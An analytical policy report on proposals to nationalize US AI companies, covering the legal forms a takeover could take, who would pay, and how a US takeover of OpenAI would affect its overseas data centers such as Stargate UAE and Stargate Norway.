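In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, argues for nationalization without waiting for a crash. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted with. He points to an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and to another who quit because the labs were gambling with people's lives. He argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are building something that could end humanity or just inflating their share prices. That is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect the labs,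 but it supports public ownership only if inspection and regulation would fall short.

### How far each legal form reaches

These proposals use different legal tools, and the tools differ most at foreign sites. An example is Northport, the hypothetical data center where an American lab rents all the capacity.

| Legal form | Closest case in 2026 | Effect at Northport |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | OpenAI's 5 percent offer | None; the same managers rent the same machines |
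| Direction order | The Defense Production Act threat | The lab must follow US orders on how it uses its capacity; the landlord need not |
| Purchase of all the shares | Schneier and Sanders's plan, if the state bought the shares | Washington controls the lab, along with its local subsidiary and its contract |
| Seizure of assets | No detailed plan | Washington gets what is in the United States; the contract generally stays with the old company |

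Bernie Sanders's plan for a half stake in the largest AI firms falls between a minority stake and a full purchase. Its reach would also depend on which companies count as the largest. A half stake in Microsoft would include a share of its data centers around the world, whereas OpenAI rents its capacity.

**Minority stakes.** The 2025 Intel deal gave the government no board seat, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI would not change its foreign contracts, but it could cause trouble with foreign customers and regulators. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder might hurt its foreign sales and expose it to other countries' subsidy rules. Some of the stakes in Cato's count are "golden shares", which carry vetoes out of proportion to their size. The golden share in US Steel lets the president stop the company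 from moving production out of the country. A golden share in OpenAI could let a president veto future sites like Stargate Norway without closing that one.

**Direction orders.** An order to OpenAI would cover whatever OpenAI controls, including computing capacity it rents abroad. If the Pentagon demanded priority, OpenAI could meet the demand from Narvik, Norway, as easily as from Texas, if Norwegian law allowed it. But a host country's courts can stop a company from carrying out a US order. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered Fruehauf, an American trailer maker, to have its French subsidiary cancel a sale of trailers bound for China. A French court put a temporary administrator in charge of the subsidiary, and the sale went ahead.

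A company keeps its foreign subsidiaries and contracts when its shareholders change, so the US government could take over an AI lab's foreign operations by buying a majority of its shares. In September 2008 it took 79.9 percent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan, and so gained control of businesses across Asia and Europe without having to seize any foreign assets. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law treats their shares as located in Delaware even when the shareholder lives abroad. A foreign data center's landlord or host government may have a right to object to the new owner, depending on contract terms and investment screening.

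**Seizing assets.** Courts in most countries accept that a foreign state can take property on its own soil, but they won't help it take property within their own borders. The leading English case is *Williams & Humbert v W & H Trade Marks* (1986). In 1983 Spain expropriated Rumasa, a conglomerate that belonged to the Spanish Ruiz-Mateos family and owned Williams & Humbert, an English company that sold Dry Sack sherry. The family had earlier moved the Dry Sack trademarks to a Jersey company it controlled. Once Spain controlled Rumasa, Williams & Humbert sued to recover the trademarks. The family argued that an English court should not help Spain enforce a confiscation.

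The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that defense. Spain had already taken the Spanish parent under Spanish law, so there was nothing left for an English court to enforce. Williams & Humbert was still the same English company, and it could claim its own property whoever owned its parent. If Spain had instead decreed that trademarks in England now belonged to the Spanish state, the English courts would not have recognized the decree. American courts apply a similar rule. In 1965 one refused to let the Iraqi government take money and securities that a New York bank was holding for Iraq's late king.

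The choice between shares and assets therefore matters a great deal for a takeover of OpenAI. If Washington took the shares, it would be in Spain's position and could claim OpenAI's foreign property through the company itself. If it took only the assets, the old OpenAI would still exist and belong to its investors. It would have no offices or servers in the United States, but it would have a lease at Northport and a good claim to the copy of the weights there. Washington could forbid American directors to use either, but it would have less power over foreign directors if the investors appointed them instead. A careful government would take the shares, although English cases do not bind judges in Oslo or Abu Dhabi, and courts can refuse to recognize even a domestic expropriation that they find sufficiently unjust.

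Asset seizure is also the hardest route at home. Title II of the Defense Production Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president would almost certainly need a new law to seize a lab's servers today.

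### Who would pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually set the amount at the property's market value on the day of the taking. Foreign owners are also entitled to compensation. In 1931 the Supreme Court upheld a Russian company's right to be compensated for shipbuilding contracts that the United States had requisitioned during the First World War.

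Buying all of OpenAI at a trillion-dollar valuation would cost as much as about four years of the Apollo-scale budget that Berg and Ho imagined for an entire AGI project, and it would add almost no chips. A voluntary gift of shares would cost the government nothing. Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the companies' stock as a tax is also designed to cost nothing, because the government doesn't normally compensate people for taxes. The companies would probably argue in court that the plan is a seizure of property rather than a tax. They could also argue that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

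Schneier and Sanders don't want investors to get a generous payout. Acting when a company is failing, as they propose, would help keep the payout low because the shares would be cheap. The 2008 AIG rescue is a useful precedent here too. A large shareholder sued, and the trial judge found that the government had exceeded its powers but awarded no money, because the shares would have been worthless without its loan. An appeals court later threw out the claim.

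A lab near bankruptcy would be cheap to buy, but it may already have stopped paying for its overseas computing capacity. By the time Washington stepped in, the cloud company at Northport might have found another tenant, and the government would have to pay off the lab's debts or bid against other customers to get the machines back.

### The critics and their opponents

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warns of "central government AI". He fears that officials who owned the models could use them to spy on Americans, rewrite history and reserve benefits for people who behave as the government wishes. He admits that Bernie Sanders's plan appeals to many conservatives. He blames the labs' executives for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment, and jokes that he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax".

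Bernie Sanders responds that private owners already make decisions that could harm millions of people, and that public votes would be a check on them. How well this answers Sacks depends on who casts the votes. If the president controlled them, the fund would give him the power that Sacks fears. An independent board might prevent that, but its independence would depend on how well the law protected its members.

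In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues more broadly against both outright ownership and equity stakes, which he calls "soft" nationalization (this report uses the term differently). He argues that under either, officials would choose which firms deserve support and which technical approaches get built, whereas competition reveals what works through trial and error. To address inequality or safety, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

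Schneier and Sanders think competition is wasteful in this industry because rival labs spend fortunes to train models that perform much alike. They point to American public research in spaceflight and nuclear power, and to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. But if free models are only a few months behind, as their argument assumes, the government could run one of those and let OpenAI's investors take their losses. Schneier and Sanders reply, in effect, that the two labs' researchers are too valuable to disperse. This is plausible, but they also want to cut the researchers' pay to civil service levels, which would cause some to leave.

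The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* opposes even a small government stake. The institute argues that a government that shares in a company's profits will sooner or later want to direct the company, especially if it is also the regulator and a major customer. Trump argues that a stake will make Americans like AI better because they will share in the profits. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the institute's objection.

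The Anthropic dispute partly supports the institute's position. The Pentagon, which owns no shares in Anthropic, spent months trying to change the company's terms and is still in court. If it had been the controlling owner, it could have removed the two restrictions quickly. But the dispute also shows that the government can put pressure on a lab without owning shares in it.

### Sites abroad

Overseas data centers barely figure in the debate over these proposals. Schneier and Sanders don't mention them. Press accounts of the 5 percent offer and of Bernie Sanders's bill deal with shares, votes and dividends, and the critics worry about power inside the United States. The Cairo Review comes closest, listing "a major offshore compute loophole" alongside a Chinese breakthrough among the shocks that could push Washington toward a takeover. It also notes that a draft bill by Republican Senator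 Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

In that scenario, foreign compute is a reason to take over the labs, but a takeover would be a poor remedy. Suppose Washington discovered that someone was training a dangerous model on rented chips in a partner state. If it owned OpenAI, it could cancel OpenAI's jobs there, but it would need help from the chips' owner or the host government to stop other customers.

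## Stargate UAE if Washington took over OpenAI

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI's use. It is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced in May 2025. The Emirati AI company G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to the companies' launch statement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies network and security systems, and SoftBank is also a partner.

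G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing the site, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). If the US government took over OpenAI, it would be dealing with another government's top security official over the use of the site's computers.

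### Chips, cost and ownership

The first phase will have 200 megawatts of power and probably 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). Epoch AI's directory entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates this phase at 253,000 H100-equivalents and $7.6 billion. It projects about 2 million H100-equivalents and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. That is eight times the compute for five times the power, presumably because the later buildings would use newer chips. The full cluster would have more compute than OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025.

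Epoch AI lists G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips, and the evidence is mixed. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) describes a quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year for the UAE, of which G42 would keep a fifth, or 100,000. That is the same number reported for the first phase. But Epoch AI notes that the reported terms could allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire those chips.

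The reported spending also leaves some doubt about who will pay for the chips. A source told Axios that Emirati spending through G42 could total $20 billion, with $8 to $10 billion of it in the Gulf (Axios, *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi*, 2025). Applying the Carnegie model's split between equipment and other costs to Epoch AI's estimate for the full gigawatt gives $30 billion for equipment and nearly $8 billion for everything else. G42's reported Gulf budget would cover the buildings but only a small part of the equipment. G42 could borrow the rest, the budget might cover only the early stages, or Oracle could buy some of the chips. The public record doesn't show which, and this matters a great deal for a takeover because Washington can give orders to Oracle, an American company.

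### What is running

In November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no working compute. It expected the first 200 megawatts in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028. These dates are uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from November 2025, before the war with Iran. It showed two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of work on any others. Epoch AI estimated the opening date by comparing these buildings with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late.

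The companies have stood by the 2026 date for the first phase. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) repeated that date in June, after the strikes on Amazon's data centers. G42 told Varghese that it had no confirmed date for anything beyond the first 200 megawatts.

OpenAI's models are already running in the UAE. In a pilot project for the Abu Dhabi government, they help officials check food imports against regulations. They run in Emirati data centers through what OpenAI calls its local inference service, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chips can't run a model without loading its weights, so a copy of at least one OpenAI model is almost certainly in the country, whether or not Stargate UAE has opened.

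### The war and the redesign

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Six months after the March attacks on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, Amazon's status page still showed disruption to its cloud services in the region. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

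Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of its six anonymous sources said the campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. The designers were adding missile and drone interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Officials were also considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast.

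The dispersal mainly concerns the other 4 gigawatts. An industry executive and another person briefed on the plans expected Stargate UAE itself to go ahead as the first phase, with some added protection from air attack. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and dates. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Work on the campus continued during the war, with measures to protect the workers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

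Electricity may limit the later phases as much as missiles do. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a sponsored press release, calculates that the 5-gigawatt campus would use about 52 terawatt-hours a year at full load. The entire UAE used 173 terawatt-hours in 2025. The calculation is easy to check, but its result is an upper limit because no data center runs at full load all year.

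Dispersing the campus would make it harder to destroy but less useful for one giant training run, which would depend on the vulnerable links that worried Harris and Harris's specialists. Running models for customers is much easier to spread across sites. If the UAE goes ahead with the redesign, the later phases will suit OpenAI's commercial business better than a government AGI project.

A takeover could also increase the danger to the first phase. Iran threatened the site when its American tenant was a private company. If the US government were the tenant, Iran could more easily present an attack as a strike on the American state. Amazon's experience suggests that a hit could take capacity offline for six months or more.

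### What Washington would acquire

Suppose the US government buys all of OpenAI's shares soon after the first 200 megawatts come online. The partners have not published their contracts, so the table separates what they have announced from what is inferred.

| Asset or right | Holder after the takeover | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | G42, through Khazna | Announced: G42 builds and pays for them. Inference: it keeps them |
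| Chips | Probably G42, possibly Oracle | Inference, mainly Epoch AI's |
| Operation of the cluster | OpenAI, now US-owned, and Oracle | Announced, but not who does what |
| Use of the capacity | OpenAI | Epoch AI lists it as the user; the price, length and exclusivity are not public |
| Weights of OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Inference from normal practice |
| Duty to serve Emirati customers | OpenAI | Announced; the detailed terms are not public |

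Almost nothing would change in Abu Dhabi on the first day, unless G42 or Oracle had a contractual right to object to the new owner. Washington would control OpenAI's half of the operator's role and Oracle would keep the other half, although the government could try to direct Oracle as it tried to direct Anthropic.

Rent would then come due. The amount is not public, but two rough methods give a range. To recover Epoch AI's figure of $7.6 billion over five years, the owner would need about $1.5 billion a year, before electricity, staff or profit. The Carnegie model has a 100-megawatt site earning nearly $200 million a month, which implies nearly $5 billion a year for 200 megawatts, though a customer as large as OpenAI would probably pay less. OpenAI could pay from its own revenue, but Congress might still object to a company owned by the US government sending billions of dollars a year to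 one controlled by the Emirati national security adviser.

Washington would also inherit OpenAI's Emirati customers. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, agreed with both companies to use AI to find investments and assess their risks. The state oil company, ADNOC, announced a multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42 the same day (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*).

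After a takeover, the US government would own the company whose software helps Abu Dhabi run its ministries, invest its savings and manage its oil. Emirati officials might reasonably worry about espionage. Running the models on local chips can keep the data in the country, but OpenAI still makes the models and presumably updates them. Abu Dhabi might therefore want to leave some of these agreements even if Washington wanted to honor them all.

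These customers also limit how much of the site Washington could redirect. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the launch that the site would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* adds that the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population. The announcements don't specify how much capacity OpenAI has reserved for these uses. If it is a large share, Washington would break promises to the UAE by taking the machines for its own training runs.

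### Who could switch it off

G42 could shut down Stargate UAE fastest, because its subsidiary is developing the buildings and whoever controls them can cut the power or lock the doors. The Emirati government could also have the state utility cut the power. Either action might breach a contract with OpenAI, but a lawsuit would not restart the machines.

OpenAI and Oracle, as operators, could presumably stop the cluster remotely by ending the jobs and revoking access. That would certainly stop OpenAI's own work, but G42 could restart the site if it were able to reinstall the software and find another operator. G42 is better placed to do this than most landlords because its cloud business, Core42, already runs AI chips in several countries. G42 would still depend on Nvidia and other American suppliers for parts and support, so a determined US government could make the site deteriorate over time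 by cutting these off.

Within hours, Washington could cut off G42's access to OpenAI's models, and G42 could cut off Washington's access to the chips. Neither could easily force the other to keep the site running, so the outcome would depend on what each side wanted.

### Moving the weights

OpenAI presumably keeps the master copies of its model weights in the United States, so it would only need to delete the copies in Abu Dhabi. If it did have to retrieve a model, the transfer could be quick. Patel and colleagues put a top model's weights at a few terabytes, and an ordinary 10-gigabit connection could carry three terabytes in about 40 minutes.

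The harder problem is preventing someone else from copying the weights first. In May 2025, Patel and colleagues recommended keeping the weights in sealed hardware that other software can't reach, and limiting how fast data can leave the building so that a theft would be slow and easy to notice. They also recommended unannounced inspections, background checks and close work with both countries' intelligence agencies. The partners have not said which of these measures Stargate UAE uses. G42 and the Emirati state would have physical access to the machines throughout a dispute, which is the danger Aschenbrenner warned about.

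Once Washington announced a takeover, anyone in Abu Dhabi who wanted a copy of the weights would know they had little time to make one. OpenAI could delete its most valuable weights before the announcement, but Emirati services that relied on them would stop, and the sudden outage would alert people to the takeover. It would be simpler never to put a model there that the United States could not risk having copied. This would be a minor restriction if the site mostly serves customers, since the best unreleased models could stay in the United States.

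### Re-letting the capacity

If OpenAI left, G42 could probably find another tenant if it owns the chips. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the wider campus. Microsoft is the obvious candidate. According to Patel and colleagues, it is G42's biggest customer and has invested $1.5 billion in the company, which gave it a board seat.

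All five of those companies are American, so Washington would lose OpenAI's use of the machines but not necessarily American use of them. A Chinese tenant would be harder to arrange because of a US rule in force since November 19. The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). G42 might also prefer to use the chips for Emirati models. If Oracle owns the chips, it would have a say in who uses them.

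OpenAI might also want to sublet capacity, for instance to another American lab, until its contract ended. Landlords usually want a veto over subletting, but nothing published shows whether G42 has one.

### Keep it, leave it or absorb it

Keeping the contract is the easiest choice. OpenAI would keep serving its customers in the Gulf, the UAE would keep the services it signed up for, and nobody would have to negotiate over who owns the chips. The first phase equals about 15 percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Washington would pay the rent and accept the war risk. It would also have to convince the UAE that it wouldn't use OpenAI's position to spy on the country.

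Leaving would fit better with what Trump has said lately. On November 20, 2026, he promised a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. He admitted that he had not yet told his officials, and the White House published no policy that day, according to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026). His only example was an unnamed company that wants to build in Finland. Taken literally, the tax would not apply to Stargate UAE, because G42 is building it. A government would also have little reason to tax a company it wholly owned.

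Trump said he was worried that "China will take all of them," according to Deutscher's *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (2026). This is an argument against leaving a site that already exists, because if OpenAI canceled its contract, the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi and Washington would have less say over their use. Trump's remarks are a better argument against building more sites. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the tax threat as an added policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

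A partial exit seems more practical. Washington could keep the first 200 megawatts and turn down the remaining 800. When the partners announced the project, they had not finalized anything beyond the first phase, according to IEEE ComSoc. OpenAI might owe little for declining the rest if that is still true, but the exit could cost billions of dollars if the company has since committed to the full gigawatt.

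To absorb the site into a government AGI project, Washington would have to buy the chips or get a long-term agreement from G42 and the Emirati government. The equipment in the first phase would be worth about $6 billion, based on the Carnegie model's cost shares. The UAE would also have to let a foreign government do secret work at a site that Iran has already threatened.

Washington would have little reason to absorb the site for training, because the gain would be tiny. The first phase would add less than 2 percent to the American compute of late 2025, or about five days of progress if training compute grows fourfold a year. Even the full gigawatt would add less than three weeks of progress to Berg and Ho's imagined project at the end of 2027. Washington might still want to stop anyone else from having the site, but the first two choices would also leave G42 in possession of the buildings.

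The most likely result of a takeover is therefore that OpenAI would keep serving the UAE from the first phase and the American side would lose interest in the rest. That could change if the UAE refused to work with an OpenAI owned by the US government, or if Iran attacked again.

### Emirati money in the United States

The UAE would enter these negotiations as an investor in American AI infrastructure as well as the host of the Abu Dhabi campus. According to The Straits Times, it agreed under the 2025 deal to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in exchange for advanced American technology. Axios reported that for every dollar the UAE put into the Abu Dhabi campus, it would put another into AI infrastructure in the United States. Based on an estimate from Axios's source, that would mean $8 to $10 billion in each country.

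This gives both governments something to lose. If G42 locked OpenAI out of Abu Dhabi, Washington could retaliate against Emirati assets in the United States. In 2025, G42 had a 10-megawatt data center in Fort Worth, Texas, and capacity at a 70-megawatt campus in upstate New York, according to Patel and colleagues. Mubadala also owned 82 percent of GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that supplies the Pentagon. The UAE, in turn, could withhold the unspent part of the $1.4 trillion it had pledged to invest in the United States. The pledge is far larger than anything at stake in Abu Dhabi, although pledges of that size are rarely met in full.

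Emirati investors also have a direct interest in OpenAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor, joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round and was one of the first four equity funders of Stargate in the United States. In October 2026, OpenAI was in talks with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock about raising $30 billion, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, Gulf funds were reportedly still discussing a round of $20 to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

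These investors' losses would depend on the legal form of the takeover. An Emirati holding worth $10 billion, for example, would lose about $500 million in value if OpenAI gave the US government 5 percent of the company in new shares. Under Bernie Sanders's plan to give a public fund half the company, the holding would lose $5 billion. If Washington bought every share at the market price, the investors would get their $10 billion but lose any future profits. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have Washington act only after the market had rejected OpenAI, when the holding might be worth very little.

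The last case would be awkward for Washington, which would be asking G42 to keep the machines running for a nearly bankrupt tenant just after Emirati investors had lost most of their money in that company. G42 might demand payment in advance, higher rent or better terms for the shareholders. Sheikh Tahnoon could press for all three because he chairs MGX and controls G42.

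## Stargate Norway, Stargate UK and capacity that OpenAI rents from others

OpenAI is to use Stargate UAE directly and help operate it. But Microsoft has rented the capacity near Narvik at Stargate Norway, which OpenAI announced two months later, and OpenAI says it will get its Norwegian compute through Microsoft. A US government takeover of OpenAI would therefore make the government a customer of Microsoft, with no direct claim on the site. The government would probably get even less in Britain, because OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026.

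### How Microsoft took OpenAI's place at Narvik

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a 230-megawatt data center that might later grow by 290 megawatts. It was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British company that builds data centers and rents out computing power, would design and build it. Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, each expected to own half. OpenAI said only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning an early customer for the computing power.

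Two months after the announcement, Microsoft made a multibillion-dollar agreement with the joint venture for computing at Narvik, according to Nscale. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 additional chips there from 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) put the earlier commitment at $6.2 billion and reported that OpenAI had held talks with Nscale but never concluded an agreement. Aker (2026) told its shareholders that the new Microsoft contract replaced a letter of intent with OpenAI. A letter of intent normally states plans without committing either side to a deal. Customers have now contracted for all of the first 230 megawatts, Aker says, so OpenAI could rent directly from Nscale only if the site grew or Microsoft gave up some of its capacity.

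OpenAI says its Norwegian plans are going ahead. It told ITPro that it would work with Microsoft to get compute in Norway, as it already does in other countries (ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). The statement did not include the amount of compute, the price or a starting date.

Some Norwegian coverage, including *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026), still describes OpenAI as Narvik's customer. Aker's account is more reliable, since Aker is Nscale's largest shareholder and was reporting to the stock exchange. Fenstad also reports that in September the builder had contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 megawatts and planned to finish them in 2027. According to *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige, 2026), an Nvidia partner in northern Norway, evidently Nscale, was still preparing on November 23 to install tens of thousands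 of processors. If the US government took over OpenAI in December 2026, it would probably find little or nothing running at Narvik.

Microsoft could still change its mind about Narvik. In the autumn it pulled out of one Nscale project in Britain and turned down an option to more than double its contract at another in Texas. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reported both decisions but still described Narvik as a joint effort with Microsoft. If Microsoft did leave, OpenAI could no longer get capacity there through Microsoft, though it might get another chance to rent directly from Nscale.

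### The British project

OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced Stargate UK in September 2025. They wanted to run OpenAI's models in Britain, particularly for "sovereign workloads", meaning computing that a government or a regulated business wants to keep under national control. OpenAI paused the project on April 9, 2026, and blamed energy prices and regulation.

Those may not have been the only reasons. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of electricity lowers an American site's lifetime value by only about 4 percent. OpenAI was also shrinking its plans everywhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that OpenAI had talked of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure but later forecast $600 billion by 2030. Bloomberg reported that Google would rent the London-area capacity OpenAI had given up.

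Microsoft's canceled British project, at Loughton, northeast of London, is a separate one. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to lease capacity there but withdrew in October 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reported. Grid power for the £2 billion site had been delayed to the 2030s, although Nscale says it remains committed to building the data center (Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). The wait for grid power is much longer than the 34 months that the Carnegie model assumes for Britain.

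A US takeover of OpenAI would make Stargate UK harder to revive. A British ministry that pays extra for sovereign computing does so partly to keep its work out of reach of other governments. It might accept a private American company's models if they ran on Nscale's machines, but it would have much less reason to do so if the US government owned the company.

### Who holds what at Narvik

The lab at the imaginary Northport site got access to its chips through one cloud company, but at Narvik that access involves at least two companies and the several lenders that finance them.

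Nscale now owns the whole site. Aker finalized its joint venture with Nscale in October 2025 (Aker, 2025) and transferred its half to Nscale in March 2026. Aker said it expected the transfer and a cash investment to give it 27.3 percent of Nscale's share capital. Aker, a Norwegian company, is therefore the largest shareholder in Nscale, which is British.

Nscale's Norwegian subsidiary owns 51 percent of the company that will run the buildings, and Nordkraft, a regional power group, owns the rest, according to Nscale (2026). Nordkraft also owns and operates the region's grid, and its shareholders are local municipalities and a Swedish energy company. If Norway wanted to shut the site down, a largely municipal group would already own the grid and almost half of the operating company.

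Norway's state export credit agency, Eksfin, joined four banks in committing $790 million to the Narvik project in May 2026, according to Nscale. The lenders may provide another $790 million for a further 115 megawatts, but they have not committed to it.

Nscale probably owns or will own the chips. In February it arranged a $1.4 billion loan, secured by the chips themselves, to buy chips for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. American fund managers, including PIMCO and Blue Owl, led the lending. Nscale didn't say whether any of the money was for Narvik, so its ownership of any particular chips there is an inference from how the company usually works.

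### What a takeover of OpenAI would reach

OpenAI's claim is on Microsoft, and its strength depends on what OpenAI has bought. If OpenAI reserved particular machines at Narvik, Washington could insist on using them. If it only bought a quantity of computing and let Microsoft decide where to provide it, Microsoft could move OpenAI's work to Ireland or Iowa and give the Norwegian chips to another customer.

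This arrangement has one advantage for Washington. If OpenAI changed owners, Nscale's contract would still be with the same tenant, Microsoft, and Norwegian officials would have no local OpenAI data center to review. Microsoft would be the main company whose consent Washington might need.

Microsoft would negotiate both as a supplier and as a shareholder that wanted a good price, much as Sheikh Tahnoon would in Abu Dhabi. It held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, though later funding rounds have presumably diluted that stake. The two companies' agreement that month also gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, and buying OpenAI's shares would not by itself cancel that right. Microsoft could keep running those models at Narvik for its own customers even if a government-owned OpenAI rented nothing there.

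Washington could try to control what the chips are used for by putting pressure on Microsoft. As an American company, Microsoft has to obey valid US orders, and as the tenant it can presumably choose which jobs run. An order to put OpenAI first could therefore take effect without anyone in Norway handing over a building. But Microsoft says it wants the capacity to serve growing demand across Europe, and those customers would have to go elsewhere. In the original plan, Nscale and Aker also promised to work toward priority access for Norwegian start-ups and scientists. Microsoft could fill the same order from its American data centers, so Washington would have little reason to start a dispute over the Norwegian site unless computing power was desperately short.

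Washington would find Nscale harder to command, because it is incorporated in England and Wales and British ministers would have their own powers over any attempt to buy it. But Washington has a lot of commercial leverage. Nscale filed in September to list its shares in New York, and it relies on Nvidia for chips. Its filing shows $103.4 billion of customer commitments at the end of August. Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to $88.4 billion of that, or 85 percent, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft's later withdrawal from Loughton may have reduced the total.

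Anthropic's share is as much as $44.6 billion. If the US government took over Anthropic as well as OpenAI, it would become one of Nscale's two biggest customers, and Nscale would find it hard to ignore its wishes in Norway. Taking over Anthropic might therefore give the government more influence at Narvik than taking over OpenAI, even though Anthropic has no announced role there.

Washington's leverage over Nscale is risky to use because the company is financially fragile. It lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, and nobody has yet committed to finance the computing it promised Anthropic. If Washington canceled contracts to pressure Nscale and the company collapsed, its lenders would have the first claim on the chips that secure their loans. Some of those lenders are American, but Washington would still have to buy the chips from them or rent them from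 whoever bought them. A Norwegian state agency could be among the creditors disputing claims to the buildings.

The US government has the most leverage before the chips reach Norway. As with any foreign site, it could use export controls or a priority order to prevent delivery, but that would give other partner states reason to doubt future deliveries.

### OpenAI's overseas sites

OpenAI has announced or discussed several other sites through OpenAI for Countries, its program for working with governments on local AI infrastructure. The table lists the main ones. The partners may have settled or announced the points marked "unconfirmed" after their first statements, so these points aren't necessarily secret.

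| Country | Site owner | Chip owner | OpenAI's right | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | G42, through Khazna | Probably G42, possibly Oracle | User and joint operator | First 200 MW expected this month; opening unconfirmed |
| Norway | Nscale | Probably Nscale | No direct right; it plans to rent through Microsoft | Under construction for Microsoft, with completion planned for 2027 |
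| UK | Nscale | Nscale, under the original plan | Planned to rent from Nscale; current rights unconfirmed | On hold since April 2026; no known restart |
| India | Tata Consultancy Services, under the original plan | Unconfirmed | Customer, starting at 100 MW | Announced in February 2026; progress unconfirmed |
| South Korea | Unconfirmed; SK Telecom and Samsung companies are partners | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Preliminary agreements in October 2025; progress unconfirmed |
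| Argentina | Unconfirmed; Sur Energy leads the project | Unconfirmed | Possible customer under a letter of intent | Announced in October 2025; progress unconfirmed |
| Australia | NEXTDC, under the original plan | Unconfirmed | Possible customer under a preliminary agreement | Announced in December 2025; progress unconfirmed |

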